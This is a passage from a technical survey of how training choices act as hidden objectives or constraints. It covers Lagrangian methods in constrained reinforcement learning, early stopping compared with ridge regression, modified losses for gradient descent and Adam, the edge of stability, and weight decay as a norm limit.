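Only the last row includes the required policy, and there the reward is the same in every state, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

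### Why a zero gap is not enough

The monitoring task satisfies the conditions for a zero gap. An agent that leaves each region with probability ¼ spends 40 per cent of its time in each, which is above both thresholds. With both multipliers at 1, the Lagrangian is 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ = ⅓ for every policy. The best achievable fraction of time at the base is also ⅓, so the two optimal values are equal.

But a designer needs a policy as well as its value. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, but not every policy that maximises the Lagrangian solves the constrained problem. This failure is milder than the one in the cosine example, where the constrained solution did not minimise the penalised loss for any coefficient. In the monitoring task, the constrained solution does maximise the weighted reward, but so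 do policies that don't solve the constrained problem.

Such ties between optimal policies are common. An ordinary reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, while constrained problems often require a random one. When they do, the weighted reward must have at least two optimal policies, one random and one deterministic. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multipliers solve the problem the "scalarization fallacy" and compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but an opponent can exploit any strategy except playing all three equally often.

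He also shows that how random the best policy is can depend on where the agent starts. In his example, only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward but loses 1 on a second reward. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. The constraint is that the second reward must average at least zero. If the agent starts on the left three quarters of the time, it should stay there with probability ⅔. If it always starts on the left, it should always stay. With an ordinary reward, some policy is always best for every starting distribution.

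The same four researchers wrote the 2019 proof and the 2021 counterexample. Their earlier convergence theorem bounds the number of multiplier updates needed to bring the Lagrangian's maximum close to the best constrained value, but it does not guarantee that the policy at that point satisfies the constraints.

In the monitoring task, the policy never settles. When the multiplier for R₁ rises above 1, the agent switches from never staying in R₁ to always staying there, and the multiplier then falls until the agent switches back. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues took one gradient step per multiplier update, the multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000 because it had to relearn. The constraints held on average over the whole run, but no single policy satisfied them, so a designer could not have stopped training and kept the latest policy.

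Szepesvári found similar oscillation in a simulation with one state and two actions. When he updated the multiplier faster than the policy, the policy converged to the right one, but slowly and with oscillations that he found worrying for such a simple example. He remarks that most published algorithms instead update the policy faster than the multiplier.

### Multipliers as part of the agent's state

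Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a fix that keeps the switching and makes it part of the agent's behaviour. The policy takes the current multipliers as an input alongside the ordinary state.

1. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of states and multipliers and trains the policy to maximise the weighted reward for each. The multiplier updates do not run at this stage.
2. During use, the policy's parameters stay fixed and the multipliers start at zero. After each short stretch of activity, λᵢ rises if reward i fell short of cᵢ and falls if it exceeded it.

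In the monitoring task, each region's multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on visiting that region. Once the shortfall is large enough, the agent goes there and stays until it has caught up. The agent thus uses memory to produce the mixture of behaviours that the equal-probability policy produces through randomness.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour meets every threshold in the long run with probability one. Its average main reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size of the multiplier updates and B bounds how far any reward can be from its threshold in one step. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every threshold, that the policy is optimal for each setting of the multipliers, and that each stretch of activity gives an unbiased estimate of the values. They also tested the method on an agent that had to spend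 at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements.

An alternative is to save the policies from many multiplier updates and use their average. This has the same long-run guarantee, but storing every network is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their policies. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends state augmentation, which includes the multipliers in the state, to many cooperating agents.

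### Whether the result is still an objective

The computer scientist Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Constraints on expected values are a counterexample. Suppose a robot must inspect a machine on at least half of all days, on average, and should otherwise inspect it as rarely as possible. Always inspecting is allowed and never inspecting is not, so always inspecting ranks higher. Tossing a coin once to choose between them is also allowed and requires fewer inspections on average than always inspecting, so it ranks above both. But the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the other two expected rewards, so it cannot exceed both.

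*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces the problem to the independence axiom, which every goal that a reward can express must satisfy. Under this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, cannot reverse the preference between them. Giving the reward access to the agent's whole history doesn't help, because the coin toss still scores the average of the two options it chooses between. Requiring every individual run to meet the threshold does help. The coin toss then fails, since half of its runs contain no inspections, and a reward computed from complete runs could express the requirement. The guarantee for multipliers in the state also applies to every individual run.

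A reward is only one kind of objective, however. In the broad sense of a loss fixed before training, the monitoring task does have an objective, which training would maximise:

V₀ − 2·max(0, ⅓ − V₁) − 2·max(0, ⅓ − V₂)

Taking time from a region at its threshold gains at most one unit at the base for every two units of penalty, so the maximum is reached by spending a third of the time in each place. The same kind of penalty solved the cosine example. It is not a reward, because it applies max to expected values, and no sum of rewards for individual steps can reproduce that. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that maximising the smallest of several expected rewards can find a policy that keeps them all above zero.

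The squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian can also break the ties. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if its version's policies converge, they converge to an optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. *CSPO* (2026) warns that such methods can still oscillate in deep reinforcement learning and often need careful tuning for each task.

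Training a policy that takes the multipliers as input also has an objective in the broad sense, which is the weighted reward averaged over the sampled states and multipliers. But this objective does not contain the constraints. The thresholds enter it only through the terms −λᵢcᵢ, which are the same for every policy once the multipliers are given. A designer could therefore train the policy first and choose the thresholds afterwards. The thresholds are enforced by the update rule that adjusts the multipliers while the agent is running. If someone froze the multipliers in the monitoring task, nothing would make the agent meet its thresholds.

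## Early stopping as a penalty on large weights

Early stopping limits only the length of training, whereas projection and multipliers start from a limit the designer has written down. Ali and colleagues trace the practice of early stopping to work on inverse problems in 1974 and on neural networks in 1989. If every weight starts at zero, a short run can't move the weights far, so stopping early should resemble penalising large weights. For least squares, simple algebra shows how close the resemblance is.

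### The derivation for least squares

A least-squares model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. Its loss is a bowl, usually much steeper in some directions than in others. With the bowl's own axes as coordinates, the loss splits into one separate term per axis:

½s(w − w\*)²

Here w is the position along the axis and w\* is the position of the full least-squares solution. The strength s is the average squared size of the inputs along that axis, so it is large in directions where the data vary a lot. (Formally, s is an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where X is the table of inputs for the n training examples.)

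Gradient flow on this term obeys dw/dt = s(w\* − w). Starting from w = 0, it gives

w(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) w\*

Ridge regression, the standard method with a penalty on squared weights, minimises ½s(w − w\*)² + ½λw². The slope is zero where s(w − w\*) + λw = 0, so

w = s/(s + λ) · w\*

Both methods therefore recover a fraction of the full solution that is smaller in weaker directions. When st is small and λ = 1/t, both fractions are close to st, so 1/t is a natural coefficient to compare with a stopping time of t. The fractions at t = 1 are as follows.

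| Strength s | Stopped at t = 1 | Ridge with λ = 1 | λ that would match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.0005 |

Setting the two fractions equal gives the last column, λ = s/(e^(st) − 1). In the round bowl of the earlier sections, every direction has strength 1, so a single λ matches the stopped run in all of them. When the strengths differ, no single λ matches the run in every direction. For example, a λ of 0.0005 reproduces the stopped run in the direction of strength 10, but in the direction of strength 0.1 it recovers 99.5 per cent of the solution, compared with 9.5 per cent for the stopped run.

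### How much worse the stopped path can be

Ali and colleagues compare the two methods by their risk, the average squared distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. Part of the risk comes from shrinking the weights, which loses some of the true signal, and the rest comes from fitting noise in the data.

At λ = 1/t, the stopped run never loses more signal than ridge, because the fraction it has yet to learn, e^(−st), is at most ridge's 1/(1 + st). But it fits more noise, because the fraction it recovers can be up to 1.2985 times ridge's, with the worst case near st = 1.8. The noise part of the risk grows with the square of this fraction, so Ali and colleagues conclude that the stopped run's risk is at most 1.6862 (about 1.2985²) times ridge's for any inputs, true weights and stopping time. For predictions on new inputs, they prove the same bound only on average over true weights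 with no preferred direction. If both methods also use their best settings, the average risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge.

The gap was smaller in simulations. With 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio never exceeded 1.2164, and at the best settings it was 1.0036. When the solutions compared had the same overall size of weights, the ratio stayed below about 1.005 along the whole path. Much of the apparent gap at λ = 1/t therefore comes from how λ is matched to t.

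The bound doesn't hold in reverse. If st = 10, ridge with λ = 1/t misses 9 per cent of the signal in that direction, while the stopped run misses 0.005 per cent. When there is little noise, ridge with this λ can therefore be worse by a very large factor.

### The exact penalty

Early stopping corresponds exactly to a penalty if each direction can have its own coefficient. Ali and colleagues prove that the weights at time t are the unique minimiser of the loss plus a quadratic penalty whose coefficient in each direction is s/(e^(st) − 1), the expression in the table's last column. They derive a similar formula for gradient descent with small enough finite steps.

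The penalty can also be read as a belief, held before seeing the answers, that the true weights are likely to be small in weak directions and may be large in strong ones. The stopped solution is the best estimate for someone with that belief. For t = 1, the variance of a weight under this belief is about 2,000 times larger in the direction of strength 10 than in the direction of strength 0.1. Ridge corresponds to a belief that the variance is the same in every direction.

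In *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) extend the exact match to learning rates that change during training. Whatever the schedule, the stopped solution solves a ridge problem with a separate coefficient for each direction. Conversely, they prove that early stopping can produce the ordinary ridge solution if each direction has its own learning rate. To match ridge with λ = 1 at t = 1, the learning rate would have to be about 95 per cent of normal in a direction of strength 0.1 and 24 per cent in a direction of strength 10.

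Averaging is a simpler way to get ordinary ridge from the path. Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018), in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, credit Neu and Rosasco with showing that a suitable weighted average of all the points on a gradient descent run equals the ridge solution exactly. In continuous time, the weight on the point at time t is λe^(−λt), and the average of the recovered fractions is

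∫ λe^(−λt)(1 − e^(−st)) dt = s/(s + λ)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. These weights don't depend on s, so the same average works in every direction and for any data. This is a path rule that matches a penalty anyone could write down without looking at the data.

### Which method predicts better

Two papers from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about which method is better in high dimensions.

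Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, favour the explicit penalty. They assume that the true weights are random with no preferred direction. The best fraction to recover is then s/(s + λ\*), where λ\* depends on the noise, the size of the true weights and the ratio of weights to examples. Early stopping recovers 1 − e^(−st), which can equal this fraction at only one value of s. They prove that, except in degenerate cases such as data whose nonzero strengths are all equal, gradient descent on the plain loss is less accurate than the best ridge solution at every stopping time. If the loss includes a penalty of λ\* or more and the step size is small enough, the expected error falls throughout training, so there is no reason to stop early.

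In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) find that early stopping has an advantage over ridge. They drop the assumption that the true weights have no preferred direction, and instead assume that the inputs are well behaved and the signal isn't too strong relative to the noise. For any λ, there is then a stopping time at which early stopping's excess error is at most a constant times ridge's, although the constant may be larger than 1.69. But even the best ridge solution can be worse than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples n. In one such case, where the strengths fall off as 1/i² and the true weights lie mostly in the strong directions, ridge's error can fall no faster than n^(−4/5), while early stopping achieves n^(−8/9).

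The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the true weights. When the signal is mostly in strong directions, ridge needs a small λ to recover it, which lets in noise from the weak directions. Early stopping learns the strong directions almost completely before the weak ones have moved much. When the signal is spread evenly, ridge shrinks each direction by the right amount and early stopping doesn't, but Ali and colleagues' bound of 1.2147 limits how much worse early stopping can do. Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if the true weights point along the strongest direction.

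### Which paths are penalised paths

A least-squares loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its gradient-descent path has a formula. Qian and Qian (2019), in *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, ask more generally whether, given a convex loss f and any path through parameter space, there is one convex penalty ψ such that each point on the path minimises f + λψ for some positive λ.

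Their answer is a geometric test. At each point on the path, draw the flat surface through it at right angles to the gradient, which divides the space into an uphill side and a downhill side. The path must meet two main conditions:

- Every point on the path with a higher loss must lie strictly on the uphill side.
- Some region with a nonempty interior must lie on the uphill side of all these surfaces at once.

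Points with the same loss must also share a surface. Any path made of penalised solutions passes the test. Conversely, if a finite list of points passes, some convex penalty gives exactly those points. For a continuous path that passes, the proof shows only that, for any chosen distance, some penalty gives a path within that distance of it.

Gradient flow on least squares passes this test for any finite stopping time, because its direction of travel always turns by less than 90 degrees. The masking rule from the first section fails it. In the round bowl centred on (3, 4), that rule trained a first and then b, so its path went from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). At (3, 0) the gradient points purely along b, so earlier points such as (1.5, 0) lie on the dividing line instead of strictly uphill of it. If a convex penalty makes (3, 0) a minimum of the penalised loss, the penalty must be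 at least as large at (1.5, 0) as at (3, 0). The loss is also higher at (1.5, 0), so no positive coefficient can make that point the minimum. Therefore, no convex penalty has the masked path as its path of penalised solutions.

Qian and Qian's proof also constructs the penalty, using nested convex shells around a centre inside the shared uphill region. Each shell touches the dividing surface at the next point on the path. The penalty is constant on each shell and rises from one shell to the next. At every point on the path, the gradients of the loss and the penalty then point in opposite directions, and λ is the ratio of their sizes, as with a Lagrange multiplier.

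This construction requires the path itself, so it can be done only after the run ends. It is close to the trivial objectives of the first section, although the test rules out some paths.

### Where the squared penalty fails

For a general convex loss, the usual penalty on squared weights can lead somewhere else altogether. Suggala and colleagues prove that gradient flow stays close to the ridge-style path if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive level. Their bound on the distance is zero when the curvature is the same in every direction, as in the round bowl. But they also give a counterexample for losses that are merely convex:

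f(x, y) = (x + 1)²/(y + 100)

Every point with x = −1 and y above −100 is a minimum. Suppose training starts at (2, 1) and the penalty is the squared distance from there, which is the same as a penalty on squared weights when training starts at zero. As the penalty's coefficient shrinks, the penalised solution approaches the nearest minimum, (−1, 1). Gradient flow keeps (y + 100)² + ½(x + 1)² constant, so it ends at about (−1, 1.022), and a small gap remains even as the coefficient goes to zero. If y replaces y + 100 in the formula, gradient flow ends at y ≈ 2.35, while the nearest minimum is still at y = 1.

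This run passes Qian and Qian's test at any finite stopping time because neither component of the gradient changes sign. A convex penalty can therefore approximate the path as closely as desired, but that penalty isn't the squared distance from the start.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, bound how far apart the two paths can be for any smooth convex loss L. Let w be the weights after t steps from zero, with a learning rate η that isn't too large. For every alternative setting u,

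L(w) + ‖w − u‖²/(2ηt) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

The right-hand side is the penalised loss of u with λ = 1/(ηt). If u minimises this loss, the loss at w exceeds the loss at u by at least ½λ‖w − u‖². Together, the two inequalities imply that the distance between w and u is at most 71 per cent of the length of w. The angle between w and u is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the length of w is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u. This rules out complete disagreement, but solutions 45 degrees apart could behave very differently.

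### Logistic regression with more weights than examples

Logistic regression fits a linear model that sorts inputs into two classes. With at least as many weights as examples, some setting of the weights usually classifies all the training data correctly. The loss then has no minimum, because scaling up those weights always lowers it further. The weights grow without bound during training as t grows, and so do the penalised solutions as λ shrinks. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, prove that the two still converge to the same direction for any strictly decreasing convex loss.

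Even when the two paths converge in direction, their weights may not stay close. Wu and colleagues show that this depends on the data. Both paths approach the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and the examples that determine this direction are called support vectors. If the support vectors span the same space as the full dataset, λ can vary with t so that the distance between the paths shrinks to zero, even as the weights on both grow without limit. This condition is common in high dimensions, where often every example is a support vector.

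They also give a two-example dataset on which the paths separate. The inputs are (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1, and both belong to the same class. The first example alone determines the best direction, so the condition fails. Whatever rule links λ to t, the distance between the paths grows without limit, at least in proportion to ln ln ‖w‖. This growth is extremely slow, since ln ln of a million is about 2.6. On both paths the second weight grows roughly as the logarithm of the first, but the penalty keeps it slightly smaller.

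Stopping early matters much more here than the difference between the two paths. When the labels are noisy and the model can fit them all, Wu and colleagues prove that training to convergence gives an unbounded loss on new data. With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess loss shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. They note that their proofs adapt easily to the penalised solution, so a designer could get similar guarantees from either method. Their stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so in practice the designer would have to estimate it.

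### Which equivalence holds

For least squares started at zero, early stopping gives the same solutions as a squared penalty on the weights if the penalty can have a different coefficient in each direction and the relative sizes of those coefficients can change with the stopping time. Ordinary ridge regression, which uses one coefficient for every direction, gives the same solutions only if the loss has equal curvature in all directions where it isn't flat. For other convex losses, a squared penalty generally only approximates early stopping, sometimes poorly.

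It is even rarer for the two training paths to match. For example, if the loss has two directions of strengths 0.1 and 10 and we add the exact penalty for t = 1, gradient flow on the new loss converges to the point where the original run stopped. But at time 1 it has recovered only 6.2 per cent of the solution in the weak direction, compared with 9.5 per cent for the original run. It approaches 9.5 per cent only as training time goes to infinity, and it follows a different curve.

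The matching coefficient also depends on both the stopping time and the data, even when one λ is enough for the whole run. A designer therefore could not carry it from one project to another. In the round bowl, stopping at t = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.58. If a change of units doubles every input, the strength rises from 1 to 4, and the same stopping time corresponds to λ = 0.07.

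## What step size and choice of optimiser add to the loss

Every training run needs a step size and an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Designers usually choose both for speed and stability, not to restrict the parameters, but the choices also affect where training ends. In several cases, researchers have expressed that effect as an extra term in the loss or a limit on the parameters.

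### The modified loss of gradient descent

A gradient descent step goes straight in the direction that was steepest at its start, while gradient flow keeps turning as the slope changes, so the two separate slightly at every step. Backward error analysis is a technique from numerical mathematics for finding a different smooth flow that stays closer to the points the discrete run visits. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, find this flow for gradient descent as follows.

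1. One real step ends at θ − η∇L.
2. Gradient flow for a time η ends at θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L, plus terms of order η³. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the loss, and the extra term appears because the gradient changes along the way.
3. Adding an unknown correction ηf to the flow, so that dθ/dt = −∇L + ηf, shifts this endpoint by η²f.
4. The shift cancels the unwanted term if f = −½H∇L.
5. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so f = −¼∇‖∇L‖².

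The corrected flow is therefore gradient flow on a modified loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

For the loss x²/2 with a step size of 0.1, one gradient-descent step multiplies x by 0.9. Gradient flow on the same loss over the same time multiplies x by 0.9048. The modified loss is 1.05 times the original, and its flow multiplies x by 0.9003. Halving the step size cuts the original flow's error per step to about a quarter and the modified flow's error to about an eighth.

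For a quadratic loss with curvature S, the correction can be computed exactly. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) shows that the flow through the discrete points shrinks x at a rate of −ln(1 − ηS) per step. When ηS = 0.1, this rate is 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.0003 + …, and Barrett and Dherin's formula keeps the first two terms. The series converges only for ηS below 1. Above 1, each step jumps across the minimum, which a smooth flow in one dimension cannot do because it would have to stop there.

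The added term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a minimum of the original loss remains a minimum, but the term can change which minimum the run reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a two-parameter model and one data point. In its simplest form the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. A gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², so discrete training ends with a and b closer in size. Starting from (a, b) = (2, 0) with η = 0.1, gradient flow ends at (2.058, 0.486) and gradient descent at (2.044, 0.489). Flow on the modified loss ends at about (2.049, 0.488), which accounts for two thirds of the difference.

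Larger steps thus favour minima surrounded by gentler slopes. To test whether the added term causes this, Barrett and Dherin trained with small steps and an explicit penalty on ‖∇L‖². The penalty raised an image classifier's test accuracy, which supports the view that step size works like a term in the loss. The modified loss also passes the earlier tests for a genuine objective.

Barrett and Dherin's theory guarantees a good approximation only for step sizes below a limit that they could not calculate in general, although they argue from their experiments that ordinary step sizes mostly fall below it. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) found that, in their networks, the extra term improved only slightly on plain gradient flow early in training and failed in the later phase where most of the gap between gradient descent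 and gradient flow arose.

### Minibatches and Adam

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a modified loss for minibatch runs that use each of m batches once per pass through the data:

L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lₖ‖²

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. The sum is large when the overall gradient is large and also when the batches disagree, so this term can move the minimum itself. Suppose one batch has the loss 1.5(x − 1)² and the other ½(x + 1)². Their average has its minimum at 0.5. With η = 0.1, the modified loss has its minimum at 0.533.

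If training shuffles the two batches before every pass, the average value of x at the end of a pass settles at 0.541. The modified loss therefore explains most of the shift, but it describes only this average and not how the result varies with batch order. A run that always took the first batch first would settle at 0.459, and one that always took it last would settle at 0.622.

The derivation also needs η times the number of batches to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation because real datasets contain many batches. Their experiments are more encouraging. Large steps gave better test accuracy than small ones, but adding the batch penalty explicitly to the loss when training with small steps closed the gap.

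Adam, a very widely used optimiser, behaves differently. It keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that every parameter moves at a similar speed. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that for most of training with the full dataset, its modified loss is roughly

L + (η/2) [(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] ‖∇L‖₁

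Here β and ρ, both below 1, set how slowly past values fade from the two averages, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. With the common settings β = 0.9, ρ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, the coefficient is −0.99. This is the opposite sign to gradient descent's, so Adam's correction works against reducing the slopes. One explanation is that past values fade slowly from the average of squares, so when gradients shrink, Adam still divides by their larger past values and slows down.

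In experiments on small colour images, Cattaneo and colleagues found that models generalised worse when the predicted effect was stronger, across three types of network. But the formula for Adam is less like a training objective than the one for gradient descent. Adam's flow divides each component of the modified gradient by the size of the same component of the original gradient, so the run doesn't follow ordinary gradient flow on the modified loss. In general, such corrected flows need not follow the gradient of any function.

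### The edge of stability

On a quadratic with curvature S, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηS at each step. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the iterates jump back and forth across the minimum, getting farther from it each time. The curvature of a neural network's loss varies with direction, and the largest curvature at a point is called the sharpness. Textbook analyses of gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

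In real networks, the sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η. Cohen and colleagues show a typical case in which an image model, trained with a step size of 0.01, reaches the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss goes up. The run moves to a region of lower sharpness instead of diverging, the oscillations die down, and the cycle begins again. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovers around 2/η for the rest of training, and the loss fluctuates over short periods but falls over long ones.

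The oscillations themselves bring the sharpness down. Suppose the parameters swing a distance x to either side of a central point along the sharpest direction. The gradients on the two sides mostly cancel, but their average contains a leftover term:

∇L + ½x²∇S

where S is now the sharpness as a function of the parameters. Descending this average gradient lowers the sharpness as well as the loss, and more strongly when the swings are wider. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises in the first place.

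### The central flow as a constrained problem

Cohen and colleagues use this average to derive the central flow, a smooth curve through the middle of the oscillations. They replace x² by its average over time, σ², and choose the σ² that holds the sharpness at 2/η. This gives

½σ² = −∇L·∇S / ‖∇S‖²

The right-hand side is the coefficient from gradient surgery, with the sharpness in place of the protected loss. The central flow therefore follows the gradient of L after removing the part that would raise the sharpness. If the sharpness is below 2/η, or following the loss gradient already lowers it, the flow is ordinary gradient flow. Together, the two cases are gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When several directions reach the threshold at once, a matrix of variances replaces σ².

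Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives a small example in which the role of the oscillations is easy to see. A simple version of his loss is

½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y)

with a small positive ε. Near x = 0 the sharpness is about y. The loss falls as y grows, so training raises y until it reaches 2/η, which is 6.67 for η = 0.3. From then on x flips sign at every step. The slope in y is ½x² − ε, which averages zero when x² averages 2ε, and y stops rising.

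If we minimise −εy subject to y ≤ 2/η, the Lagrange multiplier is ε, which is half the average of x². The swings in x therefore exert the same average force on y as the multiplier does in the constrained problem. They also vanish when y is below 2/η, as the KKT conditions require of the multiplier.

This strongly supports the view that trajectory constraints are modified training objectives. A designer who picks a step size also picks a limit on sharpness, and can state that limit before the run. A larger step size makes the permitted region smaller but also lets the run cross it faster.

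The central flow matches only a smoothed version of gradient descent's path, though, and Cohen and colleagues showed this by experiment after an informal derivation. Across several architectures, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent over long runs, while plain gradient flow drifted away. It also predicted the variance of the oscillations. It was less accurate at very large step sizes, after large spikes, and on some problems where small errors in the predicted variance built up. The last two failures were more common with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, than with squared error. All of these runs used the full dataset for every step. Similar oscillations occur with minibatches, but the central flow doesn't cover them.

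### Derivations and rival flows from 2026

Berthier obtains the central flow as a limit. He splits the loss into a steep valley plus ε times a gentler function that drives the run along the valley floor. As ε shrinks, the motion separates into three timescales. The sign flips happen at every step, the swings take on the order of 1/√ε steps to grow and shrink, and travel along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Averaging over the two faster motions leaves the central flow. Shrinking the step size instead would not have worked, because the threshold 2/η would have become too large to reach.

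He presents the result as a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem. It also assumes that the limiting path stays within the stable region, and he shows that this assumption can fail. Without the term −εx in his example, x becomes so small before the threshold that the swings take a long time to grow back. Meanwhile y goes far past 2/η, and in his simulation the run then diverges. He conjectures that the central flow needs some sideways disturbance, such as noise or rounding error, to hold.

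Other models published in 2026 try to follow the swings instead of averaging over them. The rod flow of Regis and Chewi treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and extent. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the centre, direction and size of the oscillation, with the size obeying

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The swings therefore grow when the sharpness is above the threshold of 2/η and shrink when it is below. The sharpness settles at 2/η because wider swings reduce it, not because the equations force it to stay there. The swings take time to change size, so the sharpness overshoots the threshold and oscillates around it, as it does in real runs. The central flow instead holds the sharpness at 2/η from the moment it first reaches that value.

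Edge flow's oscillations can drift out of phase with the real ones, and when several directions are unstable, the real sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η, higher than edge flow predicts. Marion expects neither error to matter much for the overall course of training. The original rod flow had a more serious fault, since it worked only from some point after the edge of stability had begun.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, correct this fault and derive both flows from one function of two positions, w and w′:

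L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/2η

The edge coupling, credited to Litman, has zero gradient exactly where gradient descent either stays still or alternates between two points. For a quadratic with curvature S, half the edge coupling equals ½S times the squared midpoint of its two positions plus (½S − 1/η) times their squared half-distance. The second coefficient changes sign at S = 2/η. The corrected rod flow descends this function in the midpoint and ascends it in the half-distance, so the rod shrinks when S is below 2/η and stretches when S is above it.

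The central flow comes from a simplified version of the same function, with the oscillations acting as multipliers. So gradient descent at the edge of stability has an underlying function that anyone can write down in advance, but the function takes two positions as inputs, and training doesn't simply minimise it. Descent-ascent on a Lagrangian has the same two-player structure.

Regis and Chewi also had to set a minimum rod length to match when the oscillations start. Without it, the rod shrank almost to nothing early in training and took too long to grow back. In real runs, rounding error maintains a disturbance of around 10⁻⁸. So no function of the parameters and data could predict exactly when a run begins to oscillate, because that depends partly on numerical precision.

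Both flows have been extended to Adam and to AdamW, its version with weight decay. For these optimisers, the relevant sharpness is measured after Adam's rescaling, which depends on the running average of squared gradients. The same parameters can therefore be inside or outside the limit on sharpness, depending on earlier gradients.

### Weight decay as a limit on the weights

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent the update is

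θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ)

which is exactly gradient descent on L + ½λ‖θ‖². Adding that penalty to the loss and adding the decay to the update are the same thing. They differ for an optimiser that rescales gradients, because a penalty's gradient goes through the rescaling and a decay applied directly to the weights does not. Decay of the second sort is called decoupled.

An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient moves every weight by η per step, while decoupled decay shrinks a weight x by ηλ|x|. The two balance at |x| = 1/λ, so no weight can grow beyond that size. For the loss ½(x − 3)² with λ = 0.4, the run stops at the limit of 2.5. With λ = 0.2 the limit is 5, and the run settles at 3, as it would without decay. The ordinary squared penalty would give 2.14 and 2.5 respectively. Decoupled decay therefore limits the size of the weight here, and it changes the solution only when the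 minimum of the loss lies beyond that limit.

AdamW resembles this sign rule, since Adam's rescaling makes most steps close to η in size. The corresponding constraint caps the largest weight at 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, credit a 2024 analysis with showing that AdamW solves a constrained problem if the run converges. That condition matters because Adam's steps can exceed η. With the usual settings, one large gradient after a long series of very small ones can produce a step of about 3η, which can temporarily push a weight past the cap.

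Chen and colleagues prove more for Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Muon takes a running average of the gradients and sets all of that average's singular values to 1 before making the step. The matching constraint is that the weight matrix's largest singular value, called its spectral norm, may not exceed 1/λ.

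Muon and the sign rule both belong to Lion-K, a family of optimisers defined by a convex function K. The update is the gradient of K, evaluated at a running average of past gradients with the sign reversed. With decoupled decay, the family's objective is

L(X) + (1/λ) K\*(λX)

where K\*(X) is the largest value of ⟨X, Y⟩ − K(Y) over all Y. If K is half the squared length, the added term is the familiar ½λ‖X‖². If K is the sum of absolute values, the added term is zero while every weight is within 1/λ and infinite otherwise. For Muon, K is the sum of singular values, and the added term is an infinite penalty on spectral norms above 1/λ. Chen and colleagues remark that these optimisers do not minimise the original loss.

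The proof has two parts. First, any excess over the limit is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step, and the weights never leave the permitted region once inside. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the excess halves at least once every 350 steps or so. Second, the run converges to points that satisfy the KKT conditions, provided that the loss is smooth, the gradient noise has bounded variance, and the step sizes stay below 1/λ, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. This proof establishes convergence, which the analysis of AdamW assumed. But for a network's non-convex loss, a KKT point need not be a minimum.

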